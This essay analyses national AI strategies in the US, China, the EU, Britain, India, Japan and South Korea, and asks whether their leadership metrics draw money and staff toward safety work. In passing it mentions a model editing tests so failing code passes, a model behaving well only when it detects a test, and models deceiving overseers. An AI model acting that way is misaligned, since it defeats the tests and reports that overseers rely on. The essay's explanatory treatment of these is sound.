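# How national AI strategies measure leadership and what those metrics reward

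## What a leadership metric is, and what counts as safety work

National artificial intelligence (AI) strategies are government plans for how a country will develop, use and regulate AI. By most accounts Canada published the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. Most include an ambition to lead, and governments judge their progress by numbers such as how many advanced chips the country has, how its models score on tests, how many firms use AI, and where the country stands in an international ranking. These numbers influence where public money and skilled people go, but it is not obvious in advance whether they draw both toward research on making AI safe or away from it.

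### How many countries have a strategy

The latest count of countries with a national AI strategy, from *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), is 95 at the end of 2025, up from 49 at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022. Another 30 strategies were in progress. The search covered 205 states, inside and outside the United Nations. To be counted, a document must be strictly about AI and cover the entire country. A digital strategy with a chapter on AI does not qualify, nor does an AI plan for the armed forces or the civil service. An "action plan" or "policy framework" qualifies if it meets both conditions.

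Looser counts give different totals. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) gives a figure of "over 60 countries" without defining what qualifies. OECD.AI's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), a database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has over 1,000 entries from 69 countries and territories and the European Union, but each entry is an individual policy. The narrow count is also inexact, because some of the 95 countries have strategies that the public cannot obtain. Researchers for Digital Action's *New Report* (2026), on AI and human rights in the Middle East and North Africa, could not find Tunisia's strategy, though the government and the press had both referred to it.

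Faveri and Bhasin read the 74 strategies available in English, counting updated versions separately. Becoming an AI leader was a goal in 59 of them. The researchers had no category for AI safety frameworks and suggest adding one in future work, so their figures don't show how many governments plan for safety research.

### Metrics, targets and indicators

A leadership metric is a number a government uses to show how well its country is doing in AI, compared with other countries or with its own plan. For example, Egypt's communications ministry announced that the country had climbed to 51st of 195 in a composite index (a single score built from many weighted indicators), according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. A target is a value of a metric that a government has publicly committed to reach by a date. Uzbekistan's president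 has set a target of five million AI specialists trained by 2030, according to The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*.

Input indicators measure what a country puts in, such as money for AI research. Output indicators measure what it produces, such as AI patents. Outcome indicators measure the effects, such as higher productivity in firms that use AI, or harm avoided.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, draws a slightly different distinction in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), between "drivers", the actions or conditions that cause or enable an outcome, and "signals", which describe progress toward one. Research spending is a driver and a patent count is a signal. But the number of AI researchers in a country can be either, because it drives research and also signals the strength of the workforce. So whether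 a number counts as an input or an output depends partly on what the analyst wants to know.

GAO defines competitive as "performing as well as or better than other nations on a chosen indicator", so a country's standing can depend on which indicator is chosen. For example, a large country can lead on total computing power and trail on computing power per head. Governments also have a practical reason to choose inputs, since a ministry can buy chips by a set date but can't buy productivity, which improves later and has many causes.

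Five metrics come up again and again in national plans.

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. Governments measure it in chips, operations per second or megawatts. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, reports that the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

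A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. A model with a middling score can still be useful. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well short of the best, to translate confidential documents, and that it did so better than one of Meta's models.

The adoption rate is the share of people, firms or public bodies that use AI, under a stated definition of use. That definition matters. For example, the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, but this is a share of traffic, not of people.

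Market share is the share of the world's AI use that runs on one country's chips, models or applications. It can be hard to decide whose chips they are, because the answer can depend on whether one counts by company headquarters or by territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, it links companies with headquarters there to one position and Vietnamese territory to four.

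Patents give inventors legal rights over their inventions, and governments count applications or grants as a sign of inventive activity. GAO treats the count as a proxy for something analysts cannot measure directly, and notes that analysts often use citations to judge quality.

### Alignment, evaluation and wider safety work

People use "AI safety" to mean at least three kinds of work, which need different skills and have different funders. Below, "safety work" covers all of them.

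Alignment research is the attempt to make models pursue what people intend. A model asked to fix a program that fails its tests might instead edit the tests so that the program passes. The problem in that case is what the model pursued, not a lack of skill. Alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent this, and for ways to check a model's work when the model is better at the task than the person checking.

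Evaluation means finding out what models can do and what they will do, which require different tests. Testers push a model as hard as possible to learn whether it can help someone build a weapon, but to learn what it will do in ordinary use, they have to observe it in conditions that do not look like a test. Evaluation gives developers and governments grounds for releasing a model, restricting it or holding it back, but it does not by itself make the model safer. It makes up much of the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

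Wider safety work covers security (stopping thieves from copying a model), misuse (stopping customers from using it for fraud or attacks) and reliability (making systems fail less often). Much of it resembles ordinary engineering, and ordinary businesses will pay for it.

Separating the three matters because one metric can affect each differently. A government that pursues a high adoption rate gives firms a reason to buy reliability now, but hardly any reason to fund research on whether a future model would deceive its overseers. A reported rise in safety spending is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the money bought.

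"Responsible AI" and "AI ethics" only partly overlap with safety work. The US standards agency NIST has a list of the features of trustworthy AI, which GAO reproduces. It includes reliability, safety and security, which are part of safety work. It also includes privacy and fairness, which mostly concern harms that a model can still cause even if it follows instructions and has been thoroughly tested, because its owner misuses it or gives it skewed data. A company can also comply with every privacy rule without ever checking its model for dangerous abilities.

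GAO collected nearly thirty measures of "responsible practices" from existing international frameworks, including policies on Indigenous languages, the tone of social media conversations about AI and the strength of accounting standards. A cybersecurity score comes close to measuring safety work, as perhaps does a count of conference submissions on responsible AI. None of the measures counts alignment researchers or models tested for dangerous abilities before release. All of them may be worth tracking, but a country could score well on every one without doing any alignment research.

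Many strategies also endorse ethical AI without proposing to regulate it. Faveri and Bhasin found ethical use of AI among the principles of 68 of the 74 strategies they studied, but fewer than 30 took legislation and regulation as an approach. Digital Action similarly reports that governments in the countries it studied increasingly talk about responsible AI, while safeguards remain weak, voluntary or absent.

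### How a metric can affect safety work

The test for any metric is whether a country would end up with more safety work, less, or about the same if its government tried harder to raise the number. That effort could change the amount of safety work through four channels.

A leadership metric most obviously affects budgets. A minister who has promised a certain number of chips by a certain year will pay for chips first. The same pressure helps safety if the government wants to lead in safety itself, which is plausible. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), which the Dutch institute Clingendael wrote with the Netherlands' own policy in mind, treats AI safety as a sub-field in which a country can lead, and notes Britain's state-backed AI Security Institute. But public budgets are only part of the money. By Stanford HAI's figures, the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and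 grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. In the United States, at least, a metric's effect on company behaviour could easily outweigh its effect on the federal budget.

Safety work also competes with model development for staff and chips. Many of the people who can train a large model could also do alignment research on one, and both jobs need the same processors. GAO points out that a nation which attracts top researchers from abroad weakens the talent pools they leave. Similarly, when a flagship model project hires researchers, it leaves fewer for a testing team in the same country. Economists call it crowding out when unmeasured work shrinks because effort has moved to measured work. But safety work can also be a complement to compute. If a government builds a public supercomputer and lets safety researchers use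 it, their experiments get cheaper, though much depends on how time on the machine is divided.

Demand for trustworthy products is the most hopeful channel. GAO argues that trustworthiness affects how fast people adopt AI, and hence national competitiveness, and that public concern can hold back sales. A government that wants wide adoption would then have a selfish reason to support testing. Salesforce, a business software company, makes the commercial version of this argument in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a post on the OECD's site about a framework under which AI developers report how they manage risk. Salesforce is describing the merits of its own conduct, so the post is weak evidence that buyers will pay for safety. Buyers can also reward only what they can see. They notice outages and leaked data but can't tell if a model behaves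 well only when it detects a test, so this channel should do more for reliability and security than for alignment.

The last channel, and the hardest of the four to predict, is what rivals learn about each other. A government may press its companies to release sooner and test less if the published numbers place a rival close behind, and may ease that pressure if the rival appears to be far behind or to test with care. The numbers can also be wrong. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index at Oxford Insights, rank the United States first and China eighth, but state in the same report that the gap between the two is "almost certainly narrower than the rankings suggest", because outsiders can see so little of what China does. An official in Washington who accepted the ranking would feel too safe, while one who distrusted it might overestimate China.

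Leadership metrics are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that once people aim at a number, it becomes a worse guide to the thing it stood for. National strategies are an example. GAO lists having a strategy as a signal of vision and leadership, and at least three international rankings count it, but GAO warns that the existence of a strategy does not show whether it works. A government that wants to rank higher can try to improve its rank by publishing one. One of the rankings, the Global Artificial Intelligence Index, even has an indicator for whether a government has measurable AI targets.

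Goodhart's law and crowding out can each occur without the other, though they are easily confused. Setting a target for data centre capacity doesn't change what a megawatt measures, so a compute metric can stay accurate while engineers leave safety research to build data centres. Worthless filings can inflate a patent count without drawing people or money away from safety research.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

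Strategy texts show a government's intent, or at least the intent it wants to be known for. Stanford HAI asks readers to treat its data on strategies as "policy intent rather than actual progress". Coding the texts loses more detail. Faveri and Bhasin, for instance, give a goal the same mark whether it fills a sentence or a chapter. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' positions in the AI supply chain and found that some governments' policies do not mention the positions their countries actually hold.

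Formal models can show what follows if effort is limited and somebody measures only some of the work, but not that effort is limited in that way in any particular ministry or company.

Spending records show a government's priorities because budgeting requires choices that can be left out of a strategy. Iida and colleagues report that more countries are adopting AI strategies, but many still have no dedicated AI funding. Spending records are also hard to assemble. An expert told GAO that one country's figures can be spread across several documents, often with no separate category for AI, let alone AI safety. Test results and usage surveys show a country's position at one date, while case histories show the order of events and sometimes the reasons people gave at the time.

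Showing that a target leads to more safety research requires comparing a country before and after it adopted the target, or comparing similar countries of which only some adopted it. The United States has a great deal of compute and safety research, but it is also rich and home to several of the largest AI companies, so it might well have both even if the government had never measured compute. These comparisons can also mislead. A government may choose a target that favours safety because it had already decided to spend on safety, and a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, which in AI is usually a lot.

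## What the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union count

A goal commits a government most firmly when it has a number, a deadline and an agency that must answer for it. Anyone can then check whether the government met the goal and, if not, which agency is responsible. Few goals in the AI strategies of the United States, China and the European Union (EU) have all three. Those that come closest concern adoption, patents, research spending and industrial capacity. For safety, the strategies mostly give instructions, some quite detailed, with no number or deadline to judge them by.

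### The American plan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on January 23, 2025. Its stated aim is to keep the United States dominant in AI. According to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, the order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and the administration released one on July 23.

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes the plan's main claim about leadership, which is that whichever country has "the largest AI ecosystem" will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". The summary on the White House's official *AI Action Plan* website uses "security" instead of "military".

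Neither version includes a way to measure an ecosystem, and an official could count chips, companies, investment, engineers or users. The White House asserts, without arguing for it, that influence over standards depends on the ecosystem's size. If that is right, even a government that cares mostly about safe AI has a reason to grow its ecosystem first and write safety standards later. But if other countries adopt whichever standards come with the best tests, the same government would do better to pay for the tests.

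The rest of the plan, as archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists almost entirely of recommended actions for federal agencies, many with a named agency in charge. It sets no targets for chips, megawatts, exports, adoption or research spending. The White House does ask agencies to measure more. For example, it wants the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American, competing and hostile national security establishments have adopted AI, and NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. These measurements would be leadership metrics, but the plan sets no targets for them.

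The plan has three provisions on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail):

- a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute
- priority for the three subjects in a forthcoming national plan for AI research
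- a hackathon at which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws

On evaluation there are more:

- guidelines from NIST, the parent body of CAISI, for agencies that want to evaluate AI systems themselves
- support for the science of measuring and evaluating models
- meetings "at least twice per year", under CAISI, for agencies and researchers to share what they have learned
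- testbeds for trying out AI in secure, realistic settings
- new measurement techniques from a NIST consortium
- tests of frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons
- assessments of adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour

The meetings are the only item with a number, and no item has a budget or a deadline. A critic in 2028 could therefore complain that the government had done little on interpretability, but not that it had missed a target.

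The White House wants this safety research because agencies find it hard to use unpredictable systems in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It treats the research as a complement to adoption. That incentive may well last longer than a general commitment to responsible AI, because the armed forces have their own use for the results. But it is also narrower, because it rewards research that gets a system into service. The White House might not fund research likely to conclude that a system should not be used.

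The plan also gives CAISI a second job, assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition". This includes checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The same staff can do some of the work for both jobs with the same tests, which is perhaps why the White House gave both to CAISI. But unless CAISI grows, evaluators who spend time comparing the abilities of Chinese and American models will have less time to check whether those models deceive their users.

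In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counted 103 recommendations in the plan (AI Law Wiki counts 90) and looked for public evidence of progress on each up to August 27, 2026. The administration had completed a public output for 7, partly implemented 54 and was working on 9. The Wilson Center could not verify progress on the other 33 from public sources.

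These figures overstate what has been achieved, because a published document is often enough to count as progress. The Wilson Center acknowledges that the record was strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by publishing a document, and it found no completed data centres or delivered megawatts attributable to the plan. Because guidance is much quicker to produce than a power line, a completion count is itself vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

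The audit also suggests that the wording of a safety provision is a poor guide to whether the government carries it out. The firmest wording is on biosecurity. The White House wants to require every institution with federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. A year later the Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement mechanism. The provisions on evaluation are worded more softly, yet CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. CAISI may be doing as much unpublished work on American models with their developers. There was no public sign of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

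According to the audit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarized the plan for a House committee in January 2026 as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. These priorities suggest what the administration thinks the plan is for. Safety work is not among them, though it could support exports.

### "The metric is market share"

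The plan lacks a measure of success, but Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, gave one at an Axios conference in September 2025, two months after the plan came out. He said that the race is about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that when it comes to winning, "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he suggested counting the tokens (pieces of text) that models process, which would be difficult, especially for Chinese systems. He gave no target figure or date.

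The White House wants to export complete packages of American hardware, models and software, and argues that countries that cannot get them will turn to rivals. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export programme by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, but had not publicly named any priority packages.

At the same conference, Krishnan and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both argued from market share but reached opposite conclusions about selling American chips to China, which is probably the most important export decision in AI. Amodei argued that the sales undermine the goal of market share, because even older chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Axios also pointed out that the government was taking a cut of chipmakers' sales to China, money that the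 companies could have spent on getting ahead.

One country can gain market share only if another loses it, whereas two countries can both raise their adoption rates and make their models safer. This difference matters for safety work. A government that measured leadership strictly by market share would have reason to worry about testing delays, because a rival could sell in the meantime, and about publishing a useful safety technique, because the rival could copy it. Fear of an American model failing publicly abroad would counter these incentives, as would the plan's condition that export deals meet American security requirements. That condition favours security, but I see nothing comparable for alignment research.

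### China's targets for use and invention

China's first AI strategy, the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, set targets for the size of the industry. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan also set a 2025 deadline for China to be able to assess and control AI security risks, but gave no numerical target for safety.

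By 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, had turned to measuring how widely people use AI. Its directive to every province and ministry, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), sets a target of over 70% penetration for "new generation smart terminal devices" and intelligent agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home devices and wearables. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks. For 2035 the directive describes an intelligent economy and society but sets no numerical target.

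The directive does not define penetration, so the 70% could be a share of people, firms or devices, and the choice greatly affects what the target rewards. If AI phones count, ordinary phone replacement would take China much of the way to the target, and the figure would track phone sales more closely than AI use. The directive is also vague about who is responsible. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates the initiative, and all regions and departments must carry it out in ways that suit local conditions.

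Safety is the last of the directive's fourteen numbered items. The State Council wants to prevent risks from opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias, and to improve advance assessment, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. These requests are sensible and cover real safety work, including some on interpretability and reliability, but the directive attaches no numbers, deadlines or named agencies to them. The translator adds that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security from deliberate harm, so an English reader cannot always tell which the State Council means.

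Two other instructions in the directive could affect safety work more than its item on safety. First, the State Council wants better systems for assessing models, with the stated purpose of improving their capabilities. These systems could also help safety evaluators, depending on what the tests cover. Second, it encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credit and academics' professional recognition, which affects individual researchers more directly than a national percentage does. Academics who release open-source safety tools could presumably benefit, but there is no equivalent credit for safety research itself, and a new model is likely to attract more attention than a test of an old one.

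China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published on March 13, 2026, has twenty main indicators, and none of them is about AI. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* gives them in translation. The plan mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, listed security among the areas that the plan's key indicators cover, but the two security indicators are grain and energy production.

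Three indicators of innovation are the closest to AI. Spending on research and development should grow by more than 7% a year. High-value invention patents should rise from 16 per 10,000 people to more than 22 by 2030, and core digital industries from 10.5% of the economy to 12.5%. These targets are not very demanding. Research spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, and China had already passed the previous plan's patent target, which China Briefing gives as 12 per 10,000 people. An AI safety patent or an alignment project would count towards the totals only as much as any other patent or project.

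Chinese planners separate binding indicators, which the government commits to meeting, from anticipatory ones, which it expects markets mostly to deliver. All three innovation indicators are anticipatory. Eight of the twenty indicators are binding, including a limit on fine particles in city air of under 27 micrograms per cubic metre. So the government is willing to bind itself to a measure of harm. This is easier for air pollution than for AI, because monitors can measure particles but no instrument can measure the risk that a model will behave badly. But planners could still have chosen something countable, such as the share of advanced models that are tested for dangerous abilities before release.

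The plan's AI chapters are more specific about regulation than the 2025 directive is. They provide for stronger algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment, a system for managing risk over a model's whole life, and rules on the rights and liabilities of developers, operators and users. These measures still have no numerical targets. But a company that must pass a security assessment has to do some safety work even without a national target, so the lack of one may matter less in China than in a country that relies on voluntary testing.

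### Europe's target and its yearly reports

Of the three, the EU has the most developed system for pressing governments to meet targets. *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) created the Digital Decade programme, which sets targets for the member states to reach together by 2030. Each country writes a roadmap, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, reports every year on which countries are behind and recommends what to do.

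One EU target is for at least 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data "and/or" AI, as IEU Monitoring words it. Whether the EU is on schedule depends on how "and/or" is read, and the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) and its annex track the target both ways. In 2025, 63.2% of firms used at least one of the three technologies, exactly matching the ideal path to 2030. But only 20.0% used AI, about half the 39.1% on the ideal path for AI alone.

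The European Commission expects that, without further measures, 54% of firms will use AI in 2030 and 75% no earlier than 2035. I would not put much weight on those dates, because under an earlier forecast only 20% of firms would use AI in 2030, but firms reached that level in 2025.

The annual reports could soon influence a lot of EU spending. Under the Commission's proposal for the EU's next long-term budget, digital investment from a new European Competitiveness Fund should address the gaps that the reports identify. A low figure for AI adoption would then be an argument for funding. Poor safety testing could be one too, but it has no indicator, so somebody would first have to make the case with other evidence.

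None of the twelve indicators in the European Commission's table of progress since 2021 covers the safety duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The omission is odd because the Commission's definition of "digital leadership" in the same report includes using regulation to influence where digital technology goes, as well as staying at the technological frontier. The report also cites a survey in which about four in five Europeans wanted careful regulation of AI for safety, even if it slowed developers down.

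The AI Act does appear in the annex, as the last of nine points in a recommendation on AI uptake. There the European Commission asks governments to set up the bodies that the law requires and give them enough technical capacity to handle conformity checks, monitoring after release and incident reports. The Commission also counts how many countries have designated the authorities that enforce the rules, and as of April 27, 2026, it knew of 10 out of 27. It could already use this count as an indicator of one of the most basic conditions of enforcement. Like adoption, this would be a crude indicator, because a country can designate an authority and give it no staff.

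The adoption target could still help safety work. Among firms that had considered AI and decided against it, 71% lacked expertise, 53% were unsure of the legal consequences and 49% worried about data protection. Governments can address the legal worries by paying for guidance, test facilities and competent authorities, or by simplifying the rules. The Commission recommends AI Act guidance for small firms, and its proposed Digital Omnibus would simplify data law. Either approach might raise adoption, but only guidance and testing add to safety work, and simplification may well be cheaper.

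Two other European strategies emphasise computing capacity and the use of AI. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is the framework for infrastructure, including "AI gigafactories", very large shared computing facilities for researchers, start-ups and small firms. These could also cut costs for safety researchers, if they get access. In June 2026 the European Commission still described the gigafactories as planned. That month it also proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

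The Apply AI strategy promotes AI adoption in ten industries and the public sector. It relies partly on local innovation hubs, where small firms can try AI before they invest and learn mostly whether the product is useful and reliable. The European Commission reports that nearly all member states have adopted or revised their own AI strategies, but that some have no well-defined indicators for them. National roadmaps contain 34 measures specifically for AI, worth €1.4 billion, out of €289.3 billion for all digital measures.

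The indicators may change. The Commission promises in its June report a review of the programme later in 2026, though its press notice, European Commission (2026), gives 2027 for the review of the targets.

### The targets compared

Strategy texts are a poor guide to what a government will do when something goes wrong. The export controls in the American plan concern chips and the equipment for making them, but in June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's models after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan. The texts also can't show whether anyone changed jobs or moved money because of a target. In China and the EU, much of that depends on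 provinces and member states with their own plans.

| Place | Metric | Target | Date | Safety target beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Size of the AI ecosystem | None | None | None |
| United States | Market share of American chips, models and applications | None | None | None; export deals must meet security requirements |
| United States | Meetings on AI evaluation | At least two a year | No end date | This is itself a target for safety work |
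| China | Penetration of smart terminals and agents | Over 70%, then over 90% | 2027, then 2030 | None; instructions without numbers |
| China | Growth in research and development spending | Over 7% a year | 2026 to 2030 | None |
| China | High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | Over 22 | 2030 | None |
| China | Core digital industries' share of the economy | 12.5% | 2030 | None |
| EU | Firms using cloud, big data and/or AI | 75% | 2030 | None; AI Act duties appear in a recommendation |
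| EU | Share of world semiconductor revenue | 20% (8.8% in 2025) | 2030 | None |
| EU | Data centre capacity | Triple | Within five to seven years | None |

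## What other governments count, and those that aim for a place in a ranking

Few governments can promise to build the world's largest AI industry. Some set targets they can meet whatever other countries do, such as a certain amount of public computing power. Others aim for a place in a world ranking, usually behind the United States and China. Japan set a much rarer kind of target, for the number of people at its AI safety institute, but that target did not last long.

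### Computing power in Britain and India

Britain's main target is for public compute, and it is more definite than anything in the American plan. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, released in July 2025, commits up to £2 billion between then and 2030. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, says £1 billion of that is for expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers, twentyfold by 2030. *UK Unveils £2 Billion Compute Roadmap to Secure AI Leadership* (Werner, 2025) describes this as an increase from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops".

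The unit gives governments some choice in what they count, though. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. AI exaflops count calculations on short, rough numbers, which are accurate enough for AI models and which chips handle much faster than the precise numbers of conventional scientific computing. On many recent chips, a government could roughly double its figure by quoting the speed for even shorter numbers, without buying anything.

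Progress in chips will also account for part of the increase. If the computing speed a pound buys doubled every two years, the same money would buy almost six times the speed after five years, and twenty times the capacity would cost about three and a half times as much as the original machines. A twentyfold rise doesn't measure Britain's standing against other countries, since they can buy the same chips.

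It is not clear how the government arrived at the number. In *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the trade body techUK responded to an earlier call for at least twenty times more compute by 2030. It complained that the government had paused a planned public supercomputer, and that the government's plans for the AI Research Resource did not seem to be based on a deeper understanding of what the country needed.

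The target doesn't cover who gets to use the machines, so Britain would reach 420 exaflops whether alignment researchers had a tenth of the computing time or none. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the responsible minister described compute as the basis for scientific breakthroughs, industrial competitiveness and public services. Safety research could perhaps count as the first of these. Reserving a share of computing time for it would be a simple addition to the target and would require no more chips.

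India counted chips instead. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a goal of at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. India passed that number within about a year, largely by subsidising access to privately owned chips. Counting chips avoids the problem of number formats, but it counts an old chip the same as a new one that is several times faster.

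### Japan's target for safety staff

Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan on December 23, 2025. The Cabinet Office's draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, commits the government to "immediately" about doubling the staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute, using the size of Britain's AI Security Institute as a benchmark. A footnote gives the British institute more than 200 staff and an initial budget of £100 million. The Japanese institute had roughly 30 people at the time, according to The Legal Wire, so doubling would have brought it to about 60.

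The press had reported the idea earlier that month, for example in Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), and it remained in the final plan. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 discussion paper, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて*, quotes the sentence as part of the plan then in force.

The Japan AI Safety Institute still had about 30 staff, including part-timers, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated March 31. The institute attributes its difficulties to a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and to restrictions on the terms it can offer civil servants. It also says it is slow to respond because it is a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different systems and rules for handling information. A staffing target does not remove any of these obstacles. To meet it, the government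 would probably have had to change the pay rules first.

The April paper also records comments on the institute from members of a government working group. Some doubted how much it could do with its existing resources. One pointed out that firms train people in trustworthy AI and then lose them to firms that pay more, and argued for a proper career path. Another suggested that the Cabinet Office's own AI staff might have to explain AI risks to the public if the institute was too stretched to do it.

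The government replaced the plan in July 2026, less than seven months after setting the target. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) promises to "expand staffing" by recruiting technical experts, but no longer says by how much or uses the British institute as a benchmark. Since it doesn't give the Japanese institute's current size, outsiders can't tell whether ministers dropped the number because they had met it or because they didn't expect to. Japan revises its plan every year, which makes sense in a field that changes quickly, but it also lets a government drop an awkward target before anyone has to answer for it.

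The government now also wants the institute to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, assess how good models are at hacking, and collect reports of vulnerabilities and incidents. It also wants a mechanism that feeds the institute's findings into ministries' rules and operations. Such a mechanism could matter more than extra staff, given that there is no public sign of American agencies using CAISI's findings.

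Judging by the institute's output, another 30 people would have added mostly evaluation and wider safety work. The institute has published guides to testing AI systems, including red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). It has also released a free testing tool and contributed to international standards. In March, evaluating frontier models for misuse was still a future plan. The report describes no alignment research. Because the institute counts part-timers as staff, a government could double the headcount with a smaller increase in hours worked.

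The Cabinet Office's April paper defines the institute's mission as helping to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The institute is supposed to spread trustworthy products, strengthen Japanese industry through international standards and help prevent threats to national security. The government therefore funds safety work partly as a complement to adoption, much as the White House does. This gives the institute a secure place in the strategy, but could put it in an awkward position if a test result gave people a good reason to use less AI. One working group member was wary of making it a goal to dispel public anxiety, and said the important thing was to tell people accurately what AI can do now and where the risks are.

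Even so, the staffing target is evidence that a leadership metric can favour safety. Ministers compared Japan's institute with the largest one abroad and concluded that their own was too small. The institute's report makes a similar comparison, listing about 60 staff each at CAISI and the EU's AI Office and about 200 at the British institute. With 60 staff, Japan would have matched the first two.

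### Japan's other numbers

Press reports suggested that the first plan would have several more targets. Digital Watch's *Japan aims to boost public AI use* described a draft with targets to raise public AI use from 50% to 80% and attract roughly 1 trillion yen of private investment. Neither target is in the draft sent to the government's AI headquarters in December. The July plan has a vaguer goal with no date, a society in which "almost all citizens" routinely use AI.

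The government did intend to set an investment target. *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (Adnkronos, 2025) reported that it hoped to have one by the following summer, and the April discussion paper quotes the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asking for it. A working group member also wanted numerical indicators, arguing that nobody had worked out how much investment Japan needed. But the July plan only has projections, in a footnote, which show public and private investment in semiconductors and two kinds of AI reaching tens of trillions of yen by fiscal 2040. Missing a projection is easier for a government than missing a target, because a projection is a forecast rather than a promise.

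Japan's government may add more metrics. In December it promised to set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor them. It repeated the promise in March, in an English outline from the Cabinet Office (2026), and again in July, without naming any benchmarks. Obvious candidates would be the number of staff at the safety institute and the number of frontier models it has tested.

### Third place, and fiftieth

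In the July plan, Japanese officials admit that by 2025 the country had fallen further behind growing economies in AI use and private investment. Four months after the plan, they were preparing to aim for third place in the world, according to the Nippon.com headline *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

In its 2019 strategy, South Korea also aimed to rank third in the world in digital competitiveness by 2030. Since 2024, its governments have wanted the country to be one of the top three AI powers. British ministers already call Britain the third largest AI market in the world.

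If the United States and China keep the first two places, Britain could be third in market size, South Korea in model quality and Japan in robot use, all in the same year. A government that doesn't say in advance which measure it means can pick a flattering one afterwards, so aiming for third place commits it to very little.

Aiming for a place in a ranking may still influence where money goes. Without an agreed measure, a government that wants to be seen as third has reason to spend on what outsiders notice, such as large data centres and impressive models, and South Korea runs a state-backed contest among home-built models. Safety work attracts less attention, except perhaps when something goes wrong. South Korea's 2024 strategy also has targets that don't depend on other countries, including AI adoption by 70% of industry and 95% of the public sector by 2030.

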